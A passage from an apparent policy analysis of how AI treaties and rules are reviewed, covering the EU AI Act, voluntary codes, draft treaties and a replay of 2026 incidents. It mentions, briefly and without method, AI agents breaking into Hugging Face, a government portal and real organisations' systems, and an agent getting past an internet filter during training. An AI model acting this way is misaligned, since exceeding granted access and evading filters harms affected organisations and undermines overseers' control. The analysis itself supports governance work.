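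A fixed threshold like this can become too high or too low. If training methods become twice as efficient every year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would need only a quarter of that in 2026, and the presumption would no longer apply to it. But if companies keep using more computing power, the threshold will also cover models that are far behind the best ones.

Article 51(3) therefore requires the Commission to adjust the threshold by delegated act when advances such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary to reflect the state of the art. It sets no review date and specifies no measured change that would oblige the Commission to act, and the Commission appears never to have used the power. A change would take effect three to six months after the Commission adopted it, depending on whether the Parliament or the Council asked for more time. That is fast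 compared with most of the treaties, but it doesn't include the time the Commission needs to decide that the threshold is wrong.

The Act has a more direct way to deal with a single dangerous model. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a specific risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk group. The Commission can then apply the stricter duties to that model even if it falls below the threshold. Like a WHO emergency declaration, this decision leaves the rules unchanged.

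### The code of practice

Companies can show they comply with these duties by following the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

Under the code's safety chapter, each company writes its own framework for assessing and reducing serious risks. It must reassess the framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company is not following it. Such grounds include a major change in how the company develops models, a serious incident or near miss, and a change in a model's capabilities that makes its safeguards less effective. The incident can involve another company's model if the two models are similar.

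The code also has a shorter review cycle for individual models. Companies submit a report on each model to the AI Office before releasing the model. For their most capable models, they must update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed. They must update it sooner if new evidence undermines its conclusions.

As written, this is one of the most complete combinations of scheduled and event-triggered review in AI regulation. But the company decides whether it has reasonable grounds. The Hugging Face attack seems a clear case where several companies, not only OpenAI, should have reassessed their frameworks. Outsiders cannot easily check whether they did, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only when doing so helps to assess or reduce risk. The AI Office has seen more, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies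 that break the underlying law.

The rule for reviewing the code's own text is looser. The Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate revision of the code, especially as technical standards appear, but sets no date.

### The Council of Europe's convention

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day. The treaty requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or companies use AI. It excludes national defence, so the CCW's expert group still handles autonomous weapons.

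Article 23 sets up a Conference of the Parties, which can discuss technological developments, recommend how to interpret the treaty and consider amendments. The parties must consult "periodically", but at no set interval. The organisation's Secretary General convenes the conference whenever necessary, and must do so if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers requests it. There is no deadline for the conference to open.

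The second route is unusual because states that are not bound by the treaty could help to call a conference of those that are. The Committee of Ministers represents all 46 members, including those that have not ratified the treaty, while parties from outside Europe have no vote in it. This route also means that a conference could still be called if a bloc of parties refused to request one.

Amending the treaty would be harder than calling a conference, because the Committee of Ministers has to approve an amendment and every party must then accept it before it takes effect. This is stricter than the NPT's rule, but the treaty may rarely need amending for technical reasons, since it sets broad principles, such as transparency and accountability, rather than numerical limits.

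These provisions cannot operate until the treaty enters into force. That happens about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. At the start of 2026, the treaty did not yet have enough ratifications.

### Reports that can speed up on their own

Two international groups of scientists review AI itself but have no power over rules. The UN General Assembly created one of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and other participants discuss policy. The panel writes one report a year for the Dialogue, and its co-chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The General Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for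 New York in 2027.

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. That left them less than five months to prepare for the Dialogue in Geneva. The panel can bring new findings to the General Assembly between annual reports, but it cannot call an early Dialogue if it finds something alarming.

The *International AI Safety Report* is older and less formal. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it, with about a hundred experts and advisers nominated by some thirty governments. The first full edition came out in January 2025, but writing had ended on 5 December 2024. Within weeks of that date, OpenAI announced test results for a new reasoning model, o3, that were much better than those of earlier models, and Bengio had to add a note about the results at the front.

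In October 2025 the group began publishing shorter "Key Updates" because it concluded that the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. The first covered new capabilities and their risks, and a second in November covered safeguards. The next full edition followed in February 2026. With these updates, the longest gap between publications was about eight and a half months instead of a year.

This change required no treaty amendment or vote, whereas the NPT's parties could not agree in 2026 to bring their next conference forward by one year. A scientific report is easier to speed up because it binds nobody, but it can shorten only the detection part of the lag.

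### A company policy with two clocks

The clearest early example of a "whichever comes first" rule is a company policy, Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023. It required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in how efficiently training uses it. The three-month tests were meant to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools, which can make a model more capable without much additional training.

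In October 2024 Anthropic changed the policy to require a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated improvements. It explained that the previous three-month interval had led its staff to prioritise frequent tests over better ones.

A short calculation shows which clock would usually have run out first. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it takes

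time to a fourfold increase = 12 × log 4 / log g months

If compute grows tenfold a year, it takes about seven months to reach the compute threshold, so the calendar comes first with either a six-month or a three-month limit. The compute rule comes first only if growth exceeds sixteenfold a year with the six-month limit, or 256-fold with the three-month one. But companies don't add compute smoothly, and one large new model can exceed the threshold at once. The compute rule therefore mainly protected against jumps, while the calendar dealt with gradual progress.

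In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because its tests could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help to someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon.

The company replaced this system in February 2026 with version 3.0 of the policy. It now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, assessing the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap that sets out its planned safety work. The earlier triggers lasted less than two and a half years. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy when it finds a rule impractical or merely inconvenient, and outsiders have to rely on the company's explanation to tell which was the reason.

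### The US–China channel

In the newest arrangement, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their September 2026 summit in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House announced the agreement on 25 September, with the next exchange due by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry gave much the same account, though the American statement used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

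The announcements did not say what counts as an incident. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes two American analysts with different answers. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, says a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, thinks the governments will focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent broke into a Chinese statistics portal, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia, Washington would have to notify Beijing under Triolo's definition but probably not under Chan's.

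玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, lists what the Chinese and US governments still had to settle: how to grade risks, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them and with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. Triolo says both countries would first need laws requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. Without those laws, warnings between the governments would have to wait for companies to report voluntarily, and OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in.

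The channel could still be useful without reviewing any rules. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack. A quick call could prevent a dangerous mistake.

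Preparations for the next exchange continued through November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

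*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, reports that the US and Chinese governments set their second AI dialogue for 27 November. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first session in September. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the second session as upcoming. Neither government has announced any use of the incident channel.

### Provisions and their use

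| Instrument | Binding? | Interval | Trigger | Who acts | What can be changed | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | Yes | Yearly | None | Commission proposes; Parliament and Council decide | The list of bans | One review; two bans added through another bill |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Yes | Yearly | None | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Uses within the eight areas | One review; no change recommended |
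| EU AI Act, compute threshold | Yes | None | When "necessary" to reflect the state of the art | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | The threshold of 10²⁵ operations | Apparently unused |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, once in force | "Periodically" | Request from a majority of parties or the Committee of Ministers; Secretary General's judgment | Secretary General convenes | Interpretation; the text, if all parties accept | On paper only; not in force at the start of 2026 |
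| EU code of practice | No, but linked to binding duties | 12 months for frameworks; 6 for reports on top models | Incidents, new capabilities or weaker safeguards | The company | Its own framework and reports | In operation; little is public |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | No | Yearly; updates up to twice a year | None | Scientists report; governments discuss | No rules | Panel appointed in February 2026 |
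| *International AI Safety Report* | No | About yearly | Authors' judgment that an update is needed | Bengio's group | The report itself | Two Key Updates in 2025 |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 to early 2026 | No | 3 months, later 6 | Fourfold rise in effective compute | Anthropic | Safeguards for its models | Used, then replaced |
| US–China channel and dialogue | No | Next exchange due by November 2026 | A serious incident, still undefined | The two governments | Nothing specified | One dialogue in September; no announced use of the channel |

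## Can a calendar and a trigger be combined in an AI agreement?

The EU's code of practice combines regular reviews with earlier ones after a serious incident, but the company under review decides whether an early one is due. No government has yet signed an AI treaty that both fixes review dates and allows for an early conference after an incident. But researchers have drafted several AI treaties, and most of the drafts pair a fixed date with a faster way to change technical limits.

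### The draft treaties

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects AI far more capable than humans to cause human extinction if companies build it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building such AI. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and monitor runs above 10²². An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern by consensus. A technical body under a Director-General would carry out inspections and test models.

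Under Article III of the draft, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. A change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either member can veto it. Amendments to the agreement itself need consensus in the Council and then take effect immediately, without further ratification.

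The Council also convenes a review conference of all the parties every three years. The NPT's parties meet every five years, but Scher and colleagues chose a shorter interval because AI is "prone to rapid shifts", and they say it may need to be shorter still. The conference only assesses how the agreement is working, while the Council and the technical body make all the changes. It mainly gives the other parties a chance to be heard, since amendments would bind them even though they have no vote.

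Their own figures show why they don't rely on the conference to update the limits. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third every year. That is a factor of 27 over three years, so if a limit of 10²⁴ operations were left unchanged for the three years between conferences, it would end up allowing models as capable as those that needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations at the start. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at that rate. The draft restricts AI research to slow this progress and lets the technical body test new models to detect any that happens anyway.

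Scher and colleagues present the consensus rule as protection against pressure to loosen the limits, but it is less helpful when the limits need tightening. If the Director-General lowered a limit in an emergency and either the United States or China objected, the old limit would return after thirty days.

An earlier version of the draft, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes it harder for one country to block decisions. Under its *Article III*, all parties meet at least once a year and in special sessions as required, with one vote each. The Director-General has the same thirty-day power, but the Executive Council has fifteen members and decides by majority if it can't reach consensus within 24 hours. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* cautions that its drafters are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. The November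 2025 version argues that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer governments have to approve a change, and that the United States and China will have an outsized say in any case. The second point is probably right, since a majority of the fifteen could tighten a limit over American and Chinese objections but could hardly enforce it.

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed that the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds above which they would regulate or ban AI models. An international agency would adjust the thresholds, but the parties would promise only to negotiate its creation. Until the agency existed, they could change the thresholds only at the yearly conference.

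*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a system that would bypass conferences almost entirely. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the compute threshold. They would also evaluate models above it during development. If they found the risk unacceptable, that finding would act as an event trigger, directly requiring governments to pause work on that model. The paper also cites two other researchers who think thresholds may need revising every couple of months, which would be far too often for a conference of governments.

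An institute may get the access it needs only to models developed in its own country. An American institute, for example, would assess American models, and other governments would have to accept its conclusions. In early 2025 China had no official institute, though five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

None of these drafts is close to adoption. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a gradual route. Washington and Beijing would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking AI hardware at home. They would then set up secure channels between officials, exchange information about their most capable systems and notify each other of major training runs. The incident channel they announced in September 2026 resembles those secure channels.

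### An agreement that ends unless the parties renew it

Most of the drafts concentrate on imposing limits, but Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies how to loosen or end them. He surveyed comparable treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement of 2015, and found none that lists conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave.

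Finke rates possible conditions for loosening the limits by four criteria. The most important is accuracy, meaning how well a condition tracks the actual risk. The others are how much freedom it leaves governments, how easily they can verify it and whether earlier treaties have used it. A fixed date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it is inaccurate because nothing guarantees that AI will be safe to develop by then. Progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope with advanced AI would be more accurate, but nobody has settled how to measure it.

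Finke therefore recommends a five-year limit on AI training. At the start, the parties would set up a new organisation to work out conditions for relaxing the limit, and they would have to agree to those conditions by the end of the five years. If they couldn't, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. The five years would give the organisation time to observe how the limit affects safety research. The plan follows the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which governments committed to research before they agreed on cuts. AI is moving too fast for governments to wait in the same way, so he would apply the limit from the first day and postpone only the conditions for relaxing it. He wants the parties to approve those conditions because some governments will worry more about AI than others, and an organisation acting alone might set conditions that were too strict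 or too lax.

A known expiry date has drawbacks, as Finke acknowledges. AI developers who expect the agreement to lapse could spend the last months preparing, for example by securing chips and data for a large training run. Governments might then have to restrict these preparations too, and those restrictions would be harder to enforce. Everyone with an interest in the outcome would also know when to lobby.

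These worries apply to Finke's own five-year term, where deadlock would have worse consequences. The NPT stays in force when a review conference fails. Under Finke's plan, the limit would end if the parties agreed on neither the conditions nor an extension, so a government that wanted to resume the race would only have to keep refusing. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could approve the next phase alone, but this would help only if that government were outside the group.

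He would let a party withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. He imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins building a data centre for them. The fastest such construction so far took around four months, so the members would need to be free of the limit by then to stay ahead. If no outside country could catch up this way, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. Scher and colleagues want twelve months' notice to allow time to remove or disable the departing country's AI chips.

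Either notice could itself trigger a conference, as notice does under the CFE Treaty. If the parties had to meet within 60 days, they would still have two months to talk under Finke's rule and ten under MIRI's.

Finke also considers relaxing the limit once AI incidents stop. But someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose. He cites a database that recorded 370 incidents in 2025, more than one a day, and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. A treaty that required its parties to meet after any such incident would have them meeting almost constantly.

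### Replaying 2026

The table shows when the parties to a hypothetical AI treaty would have met under three schedules. The treaty has been in force since 1 January 2025, and its parties include the United States and China. It sets safety rules for developers and lets a conference revise them. This makes it milder than MIRI's draft, which would have prohibited most of the training behind 2025's leading models. The doublings in the table assume that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months.

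| Review interval | Conferences before July 2026 | Next conference | Wait after the Hugging Face attack became public | Doublings during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | None | January 2030 | 41.5 months | 10.4 |
| Three years | None | January 2028 | 17.5 months | 4.4 |
| One year | January 2026 | January 2027 | 5.5 months | 1.4 |

A yearly schedule does fairly well here. Its first conference would have come too early to address any of the year's major incidents, but the second would have followed within six months of the attack on Hugging Face.

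Now add a trigger. At least five events between April and September 2026 could have met one:

- In April, Britain's AISI published results from its cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which it tests whether AI models can carry out an attack.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack that OpenAI's agents turned out to have carried out.
- On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests, dating back to April.
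- On 1 September, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk policy.
- On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI had reported this by 25 September.

Suppose a party requests a conference the day each event becomes public, and the conference opens on the last day a 60-day rule allows and lasts four weeks, as NPT conferences do.

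| Event | Public from | Conference opens | Conference closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber-range results | April | About June | June or July |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 16 July | 14 September | 11 October |
| Anthropic's disclosure | 30 July | 28 September | 25 October |
| OpenAI's "Critical" designation | 1 September | 31 October | 27 November |
| OpenAI agent gets past a filter | 25 September | 24 November | 21 December |

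The conference on Anthropic's disclosure would open halfway through the one on Hugging Face, and the conference on the September incident would open before the one on Astra closed. Delegates would have only five days without a conference in session between 14 September and 21 December. Many of the same diplomats would also be needed in Geneva in mid-November for the CCW's review of autonomous weapons, and a yearly schedule would bring them back in January.

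Some of the five events did not clearly justify a conference. AISI's results came from a test that harmed nobody, so the treaty's parties would have needed to agree in advance on a threshold for whether such results counted. The September incident looks minor because the agent reached only a chatbot, but OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in response. A government could plausibly have considered it either a false trigger or the year's most useful warning.

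OpenAI's designation presents a different problem, because the company applied the label itself. On 7 August it had already said it couldn't rule out the Critical level. If the treaty had counted that statement, the conference would have opened by 6 October, 25 days earlier. But a company that knows its own label can trigger an international conference has a good reason to avoid using it. The replay assumes that companies would have disclosed as much with the treaty in force as they did without it, but they might well have disclosed less.

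### A maximum interval with earlier recall

The simplest combination sets a maximum time between conferences and lets the parties call one sooner. How often they would meet depends on how easily the trigger is met. Suppose that qualifying events happen at random, at an average rate of r a year, and that each leads to a conference at once and restarts the clock. If the maximum interval is T years, then

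mean time between conferences = (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

chance that the fixed date comes first = e^(−rT)

The table uses a maximum interval of two years.

| Qualifying events | Mean time between conferences | Chance that the fixed date comes first |
|---|---|---|
| One every three years | 17.5 months | 51% |
| One a year | 10.4 months | 14% |
| Ten a year, the pace of April to September 2026 | 5 weeks | Almost zero |

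A fixed review date and an event trigger complement each other only when qualifying events are fairly rare. At the pace of 2026, these events would be so frequent that the fixed date would never matter, leaving the parties with only a very expensive event trigger.

Negotiators would also have to decide whether an early conference postpones the next scheduled review. If it does, a government that wants to avoid a general review can ask for a special session on some small matter shortly before the review is due. If it doesn't, the parties may have to meet twice within a few months, but that seems the smaller problem.

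The strongest objection to early recall is that governments would tire of it, small ones first. A large foreign ministry can send a different team to each conference, while a small one may have a single diplomat in Geneva covering all disarmament treaties. The BWC has 189 parties according to Finke, but only 89 heard the presentations at the meeting Russia requested in 2022. Some of the others may have stayed away to avoid taking sides. Even so, if half the parties miss the triggered conferences, the governments with the most staff will write the rules. On AI, those governments are likely to have the most expertise as well.

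A treaty could reduce the burden by merging requests, so that anything that becomes public before a pending conference opens goes onto its agenda. In the replay, Anthropic's disclosure and the designation of Astra would have gone onto the agenda of the 14 September conference. The September incident became public while that conference was in session, so delegates could have added it too, so that one conference replaced four. Delegates would have had less time for each subject, and a dispute about one could have held up the rest.

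Regular sessions could also take place alongside meetings that governments already attend. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought all 193 member states together on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Sharing a venue would save small delegations a trip, but it wouldn't replace early recall, because the July session ended four days before the attack on Hugging Face began and the next one is ten months later.

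### A standing body for small changes

Many updates don't need a conference. Because algorithms keep improving, someone has to lower the compute limit regularly to keep the rule as strict as it was. A standing technical body could do this in much the same way that the Montreal Protocol's parties make adjustments, but without waiting for a meeting of the parties.

The strongest objection is that small changes add up to large ones that no government has approved. Suppose the body starts from MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations and cuts it to a third every year to keep pace with algorithmic progress. After three years the limit is about 3.7 × 10²². After a little more than four it reaches 10²², the level at which monitoring began under the original agreement. Each cut would be technically justified, but together they would ban everything that the agreement had only required to be monitored.

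Experts also disagree on the starting threshold. Scholefield and colleagues list proposals for international agreements with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Some of that range reflects different purposes, since a few of the thresholds trigger oversight and others a ban. But a technical body that could set the threshold anywhere in that range would be deciding how much AI development to allow, which governments will want to decide for themselves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk that "overzealous actors" could impose restrictions with little benefit. They rely on the Council's vetoes to prevent this, but the vetoes protect only the United States and China, not the other parties.

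A treaty could instead cap the total change the body may make between conferences. If the cap were a factor of ten and the limit had to fall to a third of its previous level each year, the body would use up its authority in about two years and one month. The parties would then have to meet to renew it, which would give the maximum interval between conferences a technical basis. A sudden advance like the transformer would use up most of the authority at once and bring the conference forward.

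If the conference ended in deadlock, the cap would stay the same while algorithms kept improving, so governments that wanted looser rules would gain from every month of delay.

### Interim limits while the parties confer

Some dangers arise before a conference can open. OpenAI designated its model Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026 and began releasing it to selected customers two days later, with restrictions on the most dangerous cyber uses. A conference requested on the day of the designation could have opened as late as 31 October, eight weeks after the release began. An interim limit would have delayed the release until the parties had met.

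MIRI's thirty days would be too short for this. That period suits a Council of two members who can confer the same afternoon, but under a 60-day rule the limit would lapse a month before the deadline for opening the full conference. To last through a four-week conference that opened on the deadline, the limit would have to run for 88 days, nearly three quarters of the doubling time.

The main objection here is instability. In the replay, limits attached to the four events from July onwards would have overlapped and remained in force from 16 July to 21 December. Companies could not have planned around them, and a government with few AI companies would have had little to lose by asking for another limit. Finke argues that a party left with too little freedom is more likely to violate an agreement, and he expects the main penalty to be a damaged reputation. The prospect of a three-month halt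 would give companies one more reason to keep incidents quiet.

A pause on one model or one activity would do less damage than a general freeze. Companies have accepted short pauses of this kind. In August 2026 OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations. A treaty limit on the same activities would have added little at the two companies during those pauses, but it would have bound their competitors and prevented the two companies from deciding on their own to resume.

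The treaty must also specify what happens if the conference can't agree. If the interim limit lapses, governments that oppose it only have to wait. If it stays until the parties replace it, the government that asked for it can keep it in force by rejecting every alternative. With a consensus rule, either arrangement lets one country decide the outcome. Allowing a majority, such as two thirds, to extend the limit would avoid that. But the countries with the leading companies would be reluctant to join a treaty in which others could vote to halt their products.

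### A narrow agenda for early sessions

Early sessions would be shorter and cheaper if each dealt with one subject. The five events of 2026 involved only two subjects. The attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's disclosure and the September incident all concerned AI agents escaping the environments where companies train and test them. AISI's results and OpenAI's designation concerned how well models can carry out cyberattacks. If the treaty had allowed one early session per subject each year, the parties would have met twice in 2026, and a small country could have sent a single specialist for a week.

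Separating the subjects would also have made it harder to use a dispute over one to block progress on another. A government that opposed any restriction on releasing Astra could still have accepted a rule on isolating test environments.

But a narrow session gives delegates little to trade. After the Hugging Face attack, the other parties would have wanted new duties for American companies, but at a conference confined to test environments they would have had nothing to offer the United States in return. At a general review, they could have paired those duties with something the United States wanted, such as stricter reporting by Chinese developers. An early session may therefore be better suited to collecting facts and agreeing on technical measures that the responsible company would accept anyway.

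An early session could refer harder questions to the next general review, where governments can bargain over more than one subject. Referral is less useful if that review is years away. If an early session had closed in mid-October 2026, a yearly schedule would have brought the general review less than three months later, while a five-year schedule would have made governments wait until 2030.
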